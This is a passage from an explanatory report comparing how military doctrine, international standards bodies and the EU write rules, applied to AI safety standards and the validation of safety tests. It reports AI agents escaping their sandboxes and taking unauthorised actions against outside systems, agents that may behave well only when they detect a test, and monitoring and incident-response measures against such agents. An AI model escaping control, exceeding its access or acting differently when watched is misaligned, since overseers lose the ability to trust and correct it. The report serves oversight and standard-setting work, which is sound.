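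The lead agent and its team then have 90 days to write. The doctrine division sends their draft to all the members for a 60-day review, and also to other government departments that have shown an interest. Each comment carries one of four grades: critical, major, substantive or administrative. A critical comment means the organisation making it will not agree to the text unless the authors resolve the problem. Such a comment must have a memo from a general, an admiral or an equivalent civilian, or it drops to "major". It must also have a serious ground, such as a conflict with the law or a flaw that might lead to friendly fire.

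The Army might submit a critical comment if the draft allowed an agent to disconnect a network without warning the troops using it. The sponsor would have to propose accepting, changing or rejecting the comment, and should give a reason for any rejection. A working group of members then reviews every critical and major comment. According to the manual, discussion should settle most of them, but any voting member can demand a vote. Each organisation has one vote, and J-7 breaks ties. An organisation that stays away counts as agreeing unless it has put its position in writing.

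If the Army lost, it could appeal to the generals who lead J-7, who could resolve the dispute or refer it upwards, as far as the Joint Chiefs. The Army would have to give notice of its appeal before the doctrine division prepared the final text, so a late objection couldn't reopen a finished document. The division's editors can't change the outcome on their own either, because any change beyond an administrative correction has to go back to the members.

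After a legal review, the sponsoring directorate approves the publication and the director of J-7 signs it for the Chairman. The Chairman normally signs only the first volume of Joint Publication 1 and can delegate even that. Mid-ranking officers from many organisations therefore make most of the decisions, but the "single authority" means that somebody can always settle a disagreement.

### Keeping the text current

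The 2025 manual offers several speeds for revision. Which one applies is up to the doctrine division, although members can request a particular kind.

| Type of update | What it can change | Time for comments | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full revision, about 300 days | The whole publication | 60 days on the main draft | The sponsoring directorate; the J-7 director signs |
| 100-day change | Limited sections, such as outdated terms or procedures | 30 days | The J-7 director, after the sponsor's review |
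| Urgent change | Text that puts people in danger or hampers operations | 3 working days | The J-7 director or a deputy |
| Administrative change | Spelling, punctuation and formatting | No fixed period | The head of the doctrine division |

If everyone uses the time allowed, the text of an urgent change is ready to sign after about six weeks, although the comment period is only three days. The division has seven working days to decide whether the request qualifies, the authors normally get two weeks to draft, and the working group can meet up to ten working days after comments close.

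Where no doctrine exists, members can propose a joint doctrine note, which normally takes about 100 days. A note records emerging practice but has no authority as doctrine. The division reviews it every year, after which its content may move into a full publication. If the note is no longer valid, the division withdraws it. AI rule-makers could issue similar notes on subjects where evidence is still limited, because readers would know from the label how much weight to give the text.

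The rest of the timetable suits AI standards less well. Even the 100-day change would be too slow for the quarterly test updates that Hassabis has in mind. The longer cycle works for a military publication because it mostly contains principles, but a test that developers have learned to beat is useless until someone replaces it.

### The Army's central writers

In the joint system, whichever organisation knows the subject supplies the authors. The Army also writes its own doctrine, and relies more on permanent specialists to do it. Its Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, has separate divisions for tactics and for larger operations. The Army's Centers of Excellence, which specialise in particular branches of the force, also have doctrine authors but are often short of people and time. Central writers can learn all the existing manuals and notice when a new one contradicts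 an old one, but they may be further from current practice than a lead agent that does the work every day.

*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes how the directorate has begun to use AI. Everyone there gets basic training in AI, and each division is to have one expert, whom the Army calls a "master gunner" after its weapons specialists. The directorate is adding AI methods to its course for new authors and working with industry on a tool for doctrine writers across the Army.

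The gains so far are modest. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples that illustrate a point of doctrine, a task that could once take days. Others help with grammar and readability, which saves editors time. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer, recalled asking a tool to develop an idea. It produced three paragraphs, and he kept one sentence, which he thought was very good.

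The tools also invent facts and confuse their sources. In one case, an AI-written question for a doctrine test relied on an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the error only because they knew the subject well. A similar mistake in a safety standard could lead inspectors to use a test that had already been withdrawn. The directorate says people will check every line, but this makes the tools safest for experts, who need them least. DefenseScoop's *Army says it’s using AI to help produce doctrine* (2026) adds that it was unclear what data the tools draw on.

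Faster writing might not shorten the process much. In the joint system, writing takes 90 days, less than a third of a full revision, and consultation takes most of the rest. An AI tool that grouped similar comments and pointed out contradictions between them might save more time than one that drafted paragraphs, but somebody would still have to decide whether the Army or Cyber Command was right about the disconnected network.

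### One draft, many ratifications in NATO

NATO cannot overrule its members the way J-7 can overrule a service. It assigns a custodian, usually one member country and sometimes a NATO headquarters, to draft each doctrine publication. The custodian circulates drafts, collects the other members' comments and works through them with a group of national representatives. When the text is ready, each country decides whether to ratify it.

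A country can also ratify with reservations, declaring that it will not apply part of the text or will apply it only within limits. If NATO adopted Cyber Command's imaginary publication, one ally might accept everything except the clause that lets an agent disconnect a network without human approval. NATO can still issue a text once enough members have ratified it, so a single objector doesn't hold up the rest, and the published version lists each country's reservations.

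The burden falls on the general in charge of a multinational force, who has to know which contingents will follow which clauses. Under the standard preface in the 2025 US manual, American commanders in such a force should follow multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified, unless it conflicts with the joint publication. They should assess doctrine that the United States has not ratified and follow it where it applies and is consistent with US law, regulations and doctrine.

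NATO has one drafter for each text but divides approval by jurisdiction. The same arrangement might suit a voluntary body like SAFA. A company that rejected one clause could adopt the rest and publish its reservation, and customers and regulators would learn more from that than from a refusal to join. Companies might, however, enter reservations to exactly the clauses that cost them money. SAFA could declare some clauses closed to reservations, but some companies might then decline to join.

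### Why rival companies are harder to govern

The joint staff, the Army and NATO all invite comments widely but have one office write the doctrine. This keeps terms consistent and makes clear who must answer each objection. It also means that one mistaken idea can spread through a whole force, as happened in the French army before its defeat in 1940. Comments offer limited protection because the commenters have often learned from the same manuals.

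An AI standards body could adopt the comment grades and written reasons immediately, but it would have more trouble getting readers to comply, because it would not command them as armed forces do. Although the Chairman has no command over combat forces and joint doctrine leaves room for a commander's judgment, every reader belongs to a hierarchy whose leaders can order compliance. The services also build doctrine into training. The 2025 manual ties doctrine to the official list of joint tasks, from which commanders must choose the tasks their forces prepare for. The list names a joint publication as the main source for each task.

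The federal AI testing centre has nothing comparable. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work in terms of voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with companies.

The services also compete for budgets and missions, and that competition was part of the problem before 1986, so rivalry alone does not explain the difference. But the services can't leave. If the Air Force loses a vote on a publication's wording, it still has to work with that publication, whereas Meta can decline to join SAFA. A standards body that companies may leave has to consider, with every clause, how many departures it can withstand, and the strictest clauses are the most likely to drive companies out.

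Companies also have reasons to hold back information that an armed service would be expected to share. The US forces keep a common system for lessons learned, which doctrine writers routinely search when they prepare a draft. A laboratory that explains how its agent escaped may reveal how it trains its models, or give evidence to someone who wants to sue it. A laboratory might also comment on a draft standard to burden a competitor. An AI standards body would therefore need stronger rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest than the joint staff does.

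### Incident guidance from three agencies

NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026. It is the closest thing the US government has to doctrine for frontier AI. Three specialist bodies wrote its ten voluntary practices: CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA. They belong to three different departments, so there is no equivalent of J-7 below the White House to settle disputes among them.

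The agencies consulted more people about the subject of the guidance than about its text. According to NIST, more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, and the guidance builds on that meeting. ExecutiveGov names only the members of Task Group 8, part of a consortium that NIST convenes, as giving feedback on the document itself. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. By contrast, NIST is inviting public comments on CAISSI's November draft on AI uplift until 22 February 2027.

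The ten practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises each one. Before an incident, companies should give agents only the access they need for the task, route network access through a monitored gateway, and assume agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should also hold drills and bring in outside auditors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should start or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

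To detect trouble, companies should monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and keep the logs where agents cannot alter them. They should plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. They should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and assume that a model's output might contain an attack on the monitor reading it.

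Once an agent has broken its limits, the company should shut it down automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights where investigators need them. Both people and AI models from a different family should verify the key facts, since related models might share the same faults. Before restarting, the company should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reward the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better.

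The company should then tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target. It should meet its legal reporting duties and also voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, it should also tell the public as early as feasible.

Some of this, such as keeping logs out of agents' reach, could become a standard, while the senior leaders' decision about risk would remain a matter for doctrine. National Law Review predicts that courts and others will treat the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and that their definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If that happens, the threat of losing a lawsuit or paying more for insurance will push companies to comply, partly filling the role of orders in an army. That pressure would probably be uneven and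 come after the harm, and a court might fault a company for departing from a practice that the agencies meant as flexible advice.

The narrow group of commenters may have influenced the text. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face or an Australian government health portal. Under the guidance, laboratories should notify such victims, but it contains no advice on how victims can protect themselves.

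The piece also objects that the monitoring advice leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act on other people's systems. Its author works for a company that sells security services, but the gap matters to any organisation that an agent might break into. A hospital or the operator of a government portal would have had good reason to raise it. Under the joint doctrine process, other government departments can at least ask to see the draft.

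The guidance also excludes incidents in which an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The agencies treat the agent's actions in these cases as instructed, which makes sense for studying how agents go wrong on their own. But a security team in the first hour of an incident often won't know who gave the instruction, and would need to start the same shutdown either way.

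NIST plans to update its general handbook on responding to security incidents and, according to MeriTalk, may add a section on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways. A laboratory with an escaped agent could then have two federal documents to consult. If they gave different advice on when to restart the agent, the laboratory would need to know which one took precedence. In joint doctrine, the preface of every publication states this.

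## How standards committees write by consensus

Most international standards come from committees in which nobody has the power to end an argument, as somebody always does in the joint doctrine system. The members therefore negotiate until few of them still object. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work this way and share a committee on AI. The European Union relies on a similar committee to fill in the details of its AI Act. That committee's first standard took legal effect in October 2026, 18 months after the full set of standards was due.

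### From proposal to publication

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The bodies that take an active part in a committee are its participating members, or P-members, and each has one vote. Companies have no vote, but national bodies nominate many company employees as experts.

Suppose the British body wanted an international standard for the agent test described earlier, in which a model fails if it reaches an outside system in more than five of 500 runs. The proposal would go through these stages:

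| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, and four or five countries willing to supply experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A small group of experts writes the text | Agreement within the group | Depends on the project |
| Committee draft (optional at ISO) | P-members comment, sometimes on several drafts | Consensus; if that is in doubt, two-thirds of the P-members voting can be enough | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
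| Enquiry | Every ISO member can vote and comment | Two-thirds of P-members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text; ISO skips this if the enquiry led to no technical changes | The same as for the enquiry | 8 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects and issues the text | No vote | About 6 weeks |

With one committee draft, the fixed periods add up to roughly a year, but an ISO standard usually takes about three years. That is more than three times as long as a full revision of a US joint publication. Most of that time goes into writing the draft and settling comments on it.

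Under the two thresholds at the enquiry stage, which Standards Norway sets out in its guide to the process, countries that took no part in the drafting can decide whether a contested draft passes. If 30 P-members vote and ten oppose the agent test, exactly two-thirds are in favour. If no other country votes, the draft still fails, because a third of all votes are negative. But if 20 countries outside the committee all vote yes, only ten votes in 50 are negative, and the draft passes. To help these countries judge a draft, ISO tells its members to circulate it as widely as possible at home and to base their votes on the comments.

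### What counts as consensus

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group of stakeholders. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not have to be unanimous.

If the Japanese delegation objected that five escapes in 500 runs was too lenient, the committee's leaders would have to hear the objection and try to resolve it. If they failed, they could still declare consensus, because an objector has no veto. The leaders have a good deal of discretion, since they judge whether the opposition is sustained and whether it comes from an important part of those concerned. A national body that disagrees with their decision can appeal within ISO or IEC.

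The easiest way to remove an objection is often to make the text vaguer. A committee that cannot agree on a limit of five escapes might instead require each developer to set and justify its own limit. Every delegation could accept that wording, but one developer could then allow five escapes and another fifty.

### Rough consensus on the internet

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate over the internet, has no national delegations and no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, criticise a draft or submit one. People take part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Working groups settle technical questions by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. The chairs decide whether a group has reached it, sometimes after asking people in a meeting to hum for or against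 an idea. The IETF also values proof that a design works in real software.

Under IETF guidance, the chairs should judge whether the group has properly addressed an objection rather than simply count the objectors. One engineer who showed that the agent test's logs missed an escape route could hold up a draft that a hundred people supported. An objection that the group had already answered would not block the draft, even if a hundred people repeated it. This makes it harder for a company to win by sending more employees, although a company that pays several engineers to follow the discussion still has an advantage over a volunteer. The approach also gives the chairs a lot of influence.

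Other bodies check the chairs' work. The Internet Engineering Steering Group usually gives the whole IETF at least two weeks to comment on a finished draft, then decides whether to approve it. A separate publisher, the RFC Editor, edits and issues the text. Someone who thinks a working group ignored an objection can appeal to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board. The board of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF, hears only complaints that the procedures themselves are unfair or inadequate.

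A committee chosen by lottery fills most seats on the steering group and the architecture board. Its ten voting members are volunteers with a record of taking part, and no more than two can have the same employer. SAFA could use this method to stop its three founding companies from filling every senior post.

### How the EU turns a law into standards

The EU divides the work on its AI Act among legislators, the European Commission and private standards bodies. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, set what EU lawyers call "essential requirements". For example, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act leaves standards bodies to explain what level is appropriate and how to measure it. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985.

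The Commission requested standards for the AI Act from CEN and CENELEC, which had already set up a committee on AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that the committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. The experts write the drafts, outsiders can comment through their national standards bodies during a public enquiry, and only those national bodies vote.

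The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following this harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply another way, but it must itself show that its method meets those requirements.

The European Commission told the EU's ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain what the law means but do not write the standards, and the Commission may not interfere in technical content that satisfies the law and the Commission's request. After a standard is cited, a member state or the Parliament can formally object to it, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

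The Commission has been willing to reject a standard even when adopting it would have saved time. It ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing management standard for organisations that develop or use AI, did not meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the two define "risk" differently. The ISO standard is largely about risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 therefore had to write another standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

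### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August, but the two bodies missed that as well, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Slides filed with the Council of the EU in 2025 attribute the delay to the novelty and complexity of the work and the time that consensus takes. Many of the experts who joined were also new to drafting standards. The first deadline was optimistic too, allowing 23 months when a European standard takes about six years on average, according to a Commission figure reported in Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). JTC 21's first standard took legal effect 41 months after the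 original request, which is quick for the European system, though still slow for AI.

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that supervise the committees of CEN and CENELEC postponed any new JTC 21 project with no direct link to the Commission's request, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee. Two weeks later the boards adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. If a draft passed the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. The boards wanted the standards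 ready by the last quarter of 2026.

CEN and CENELEC save time when they skip the vote, but the experts then don't deal with comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard. If a hospital pointed out during the enquiry that a test for diagnostic software missed a common error, companies could follow the faulty test until the next version came out. Several members of JTC 21 warned that the fast track could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

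In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law itself. The resulting regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026. It moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, the rules will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the postponement was meant to allow time to finish the standards.

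A private committee's delay therefore helped postpone public protections by 16 months. Separating the functions this way creates a risk of such delays, because a company that wants a law to start later has a reason to prolong arguments about the standards. The difficulty of the work alone could explain JTC 21's delay.

By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286, and the others were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for how AI providers set up and run a quality management system. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, about 11 weeks after CEN and CENELEC announced its publication. A company can use EN 18286 to show that it has sound procedures for checking accuracy, but it cannot yet use a harmonised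 standard to show that its hiring software is accurate enough.

In October the Commission also proposed cutting the average time for a standard across the whole European system from six years to four. Under the proposal, companies could rely on some intermediate results before a standard was complete, and other standards organisations could contribute in urgent or very specialised fields. The Parliament and the Council still have to consider it.

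### The Commission's fallback

The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do too little for fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected within a reasonable time. Representatives of the member states vote on the Commission's text. A company that follows it gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission must withdraw the text after citing a standard that covers the same requirements.

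This would bring the EU much closer to the single-body model. The Commission would decide what it needed, write the text and enforce some of the Act through its AI Office. Member states could still reject the text.

The Commission has so far avoided common specifications. The two missed deadlines arguably met one of the conditions for them, but in February 2026 the Commission told the ombudsman that it had no plans to use them. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its stated reason was that committee standards reflect current technical knowledge and a consensus between industry and society. Postponing the law was probably also easier than finding enough specialists to write the specifications. However, committees have less reason to hurry if they expect the Commission to wait.

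### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's work for the Act covers high-risk systems, so it does little to settle what frontier model developers must do. As of October 2026, the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers can instead follow a code of practice, which a much smaller group wrote.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio. Around a thousand people and organisations joined the process and could comment on successive drafts, but the chairs did not need their agreement. The work ran from September 2024 to 10 July 2025, finishing about two months late. It took a little over nine months, compared with 41 months for JTC 21's first standard.

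The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTC 21, which had to write a harder kind of text. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should have clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce. The safety chapter of the code describes how developers should assess and reduce severe risks, but lets them define which levels of risk they will accept. The chairs could finish sooner partly because they left that question open.

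The code also has less legal force. A company can decline to sign it, as Meta did, or sign only one chapter, as xAI did with the safety chapter. Signing does not bring the formal presumption of compliance, although the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports.

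Commenting on the code was easier than joining JTC 21 because it did not require a nomination from a national standards body. Participation was still unequal, because model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* describes an investigation in which two campaign groups concluded that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process. These companies had leverage even without special access, since a voluntary code that none of them signed would have achieved little. Lobbyists also had only 13 authors to persuade, whereas on JTC 21 they would have needed support from many national delegations.

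### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) is the best-known attempt to find out who writes the European AI standards. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 and classed 55% of them as representing companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). In written questions to the European Commission (2025), it put academics at 16% and civil society at 9%.

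The group had to work out affiliations itself because JTC 21 publishes no list of members with their employers. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The count therefore covers only the people the group could identify, who may not be typical. If JTC 21 had 300 members, company representatives and consultants could have made up anywhere from 26% of the committee, counting only the 78 identified, to 78%, if all 157 unidentified members also belonged to those categories.

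JTC 21's own survey, launched in March 2025, showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to the Commission. This appears to contradict the campaigners' result, but the two may be compatible if the survey counted consultants as independents. The same 143 people would then divide into 54 from companies and 89 others (62%). The meaning of that majority would then depend on who the consultants' clients were, because a consultant who advises small hospitals has different interests from one whose main client is a large AI company. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent.

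The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are also the main users of the standards. It rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude people who work for providers of AI systems. This is a good argument for including companies when a committee designs a test, since the developers of hiring software know where it tends to fail. The argument is weaker when the committee decides how many qualified applicants such software may wrongly reject, because engineers have no special authority on that question. A trade union or a group representing disabled people has a strong claim to be heard on it.

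Membership numbers are also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and helped to write EN 18286, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU pays these organisations to take part, but ETUC's grant, which averages €366,000 a year, has to cover its work on standards in every field, including AI. The environmental coalition ECOS follows the AI work but takes little part in the technical discussions.

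Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration by the Commission, but asked it to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about who said what and who they work for. The survey results are also on the committee's closed platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied or who counted as independent.

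## Testing whether a draft standard works

A committee can agree on a safety test that nobody has run. Testing a draft standard means finding out whether meeting it is evidence that a model is safe, whereas "testing" in AI safety usually means running a model to see whether it meets a standard.

The drafters of the agent test, which allows at most five escapes in 500 runs, need to know whether models that pass it escape less often in ordinary use (the test's validity) and whether two laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same model (its reproducibility). They also need to know whether a developer could pass the test without making the model any safer.

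Drafters can start by trying the draft on models whose behaviour they already know. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) did this with an auditing tool called SimpleAudit, whose scores responded to a known difference in safety between models. In some of those models, the ability to refuse requests had been deliberately removed. A test that misses such a large difference is useless, but passing this check doesn't show that a test can distinguish between two ordinary models.

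### Two independent implementations

Under the IETF's 1996 process, a specification could not leave the first of three stages until at least two teams had built software from it, using different code, and the programs had worked together. Huston (2021), in *Running Code*, traces the IETF's insistence on working software to its rivalry with an official set of network standards that produced many documents but few usable products.

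The rule tests the wording as well as the design. An engineer who writes both the specification and the first program will fill gaps in the text from memory without noticing. A second team has only the specification, so if its program cannot exchange data with the first one, the specification has probably left something out.

In practice, few specifications advanced. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) merged the top two stages and dropped the formal report on whether implementations worked together. The final stage still requires at least two independent implementations, but widespread, successful use now counts as proof that they work together. The first stage usually requires no working software. In August 2021, Huston counted 4,832 documents on the standards track, of which 79% were still at the first stage and 2.5% had reached the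 last. He suspects that most participants see no practical difference between the two stages.

*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision, keeps the two-implementation rule. It also lets the steering group require working software at the first stage if a specification affects the internet's core protocols. An AI standards body could likewise require a trial at the first stage for any test a company must pass before releasing a model. If the trial came later, companies would probably treat the untested version as final, as they do with internet standards.

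Incompatibility is harder to notice between two versions of a safety test than between two internet programs, which fail to connect. Both versions of the test will produce a score, and nobody will learn that they disagree unless someone runs both on the same model.

### Draft doctrine in the field

Two teams can implement a bad idea consistently, so armies also test ideas against an opponent. In 1963 the US Army set up the 11th Air Assault Division (Test) to find out whether troops could fight mainly from helicopters. In autumn 1964 it fought a mock campaign in the Carolinas against the 82nd Airborne Division. The Army adopted the concept the following year and sent a division organized around it to Vietnam.

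Training centres provide evidence more steadily. At the National Training Center in California, visiting units have fought a permanent opposing force since the early 1980s. Laser equipment records the hits, and observers lead a discussion after each mock battle about what went wrong. The centre exists mainly to train units, but if many of them make the same mistake, the manual may be at fault.

An exercise can also mislead. In 1941 the Army held large manoeuvres in Louisiana and the Carolinas, partly to see whether mobile antitank guns could stop massed tanks. The guns did well, but the umpires' rules made them deadlier than they would be in battle. General Lesley McNair, who directed the manoeuvres, was also a leading advocate of the guns. The Army built a tank destroyer force around the idea, found in combat that much of its doctrine did not work, and abolished the force soon after the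 war.

This is a good reason for someone other than the drafters to design the trial. For the incident-reporting rule, an outside team could release an agent into a copy of a company's network, ask the staff to follow the draft, and have a hospital play the victim. This trial would cost more than the tabletop exercises NIST has in mind, but it would also show whether the company's monitors noticed the agent.

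### What a pass means

A model can pass a safety test because it is incompetent. *HarnessRisk* (2026), which tests the software that connects models to tools, warns that a low success rate for attacks may mean the model refused, failed to reach the relevant tool, or was bad at the whole task. In the agent test, a model with no escapes might have been unable to find the way out, and its successor might find it. The test should therefore include some runs in which the tester tells the model to escape, to see whether it can.

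Problems in the test environment may also cause a model to fail. Government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran a joint exercise mainly to study test methods. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the agent ran into faulty or missing files in about half of the hacking runs they scanned. A tester who looked only at the scores could conclude that the model was weak when the files were the problem.

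In the exercise's tests of fraud and data leaks, some agents appeared to detect that they were in a simulation. One filled in an application with a fake identity but advised against doing so in real life. Such a model might behave better in real use than in the test, but a model that can detect tests could also behave well only when it detects one.

Besides objecting that models change too quickly between measurements, Nguyen and colleagues list two other weaknesses of current AI evaluations. Benchmarks saturate, meaning that nearly all the leading models score close to the maximum and can no longer be distinguished by their scores. Also, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results.

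The software around a model can change even when the model does not. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) ran six variants of a model through different "harnesses", the software that gives an agent its tools and feedback. The average share of coding tasks solved ranged from 2.14% to 9.27% depending on the harness. These scores measure ability, but the harness also affects safety results, since an agent cannot misuse a tool that the tester never gave it. A certificate should therefore name the harness and lapse when the developer substantially changes that harness.

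### How much results vary between testers

Chance alone can produce different verdicts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping in each independent run. It will average five escapes in 500 runs and pass the agent test about 62% of the time. If a model passes with probability *p*, two testers working separately will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which here is 47%.

The drafters could allow for this by setting a stricter pass mark. If they allowed only one escape in 500 runs, a model with a true rate of 1% would pass 4% of the time. But a better model, with a true rate of 0.4%, would fail about 59% of the time. More runs would reduce both errors but cost more.

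Real evaluations can produce quite different scores when testers repeat them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95 tool-using tasks 23 times without changing the configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Part of the variation came from the agent, which took different routes to the answer. The rest came from the AI model that graded it, which wrote new marking criteria for every run.

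Repeating a test makes its result more reliable. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, one run on an ordinary safe model typically landed 8.3 points (out of 100) from the ten-run score, while the average of nine runs landed 0.9 points away. Seah and colleagues found that in their hacking tests most of the gain came from the first five attempts at each task. They also found that an average can hide inconsistent results. On one benchmark, the same agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about half the tasks. When a test checks whether an agent can escape, one success in ten attempts may matter more than the nine failures.

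Some tests give steadier results. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reran part of its safety benchmark on one agent, and the number of successful attacks changed by at most one in 27 of 30 risk categories. But each category contains only a few cases, so a change of one can still be large as a percentage.

Two testers rarely make all the same choices, and these differences can affect results more than chance does. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three small open-weight models on five benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness and social bias. They varied the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. This gave 48 shared set-ups on four of the benchmarks and 12 on the fifth, all based on common practice. For each pair of models, A and B, they counted the set-ups in which each model beat the other, then divided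 the smaller count by the total number of set-ups. If A won 30 of 48 and B won 18, the result would be 18/48, or 37.5%. Zero would mean that none of the set-ups reversed the ranking.

On every benchmark, at least one pair of models swapped order under some choice of set-up. On XSTest, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, the three models could rank in any of the six possible orders, depending on the set-up. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues ran one model through three popular testing packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on a truthfulness benchmark and 22.7 on a bias benchmark.

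The packages disagreed because they measured different things under the same name. For instance, one compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full answers, while another compared those for the letters A to D. The IETF's second implementation exposes this kind of gap. The models in the main experiment were small and compressed to run on consumer hardware, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier models, but the ambiguity in the benchmarks would affect a model of any size.

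Seah and colleagues found much less sensitivity in their hacking tests. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on overall success, partly because the agents found other ways to run the same commands. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Grading was a bigger problem. In the tests of fraud and data leaks, one AI judge disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. If an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders marked it as a failure, but some AI judges passed it.

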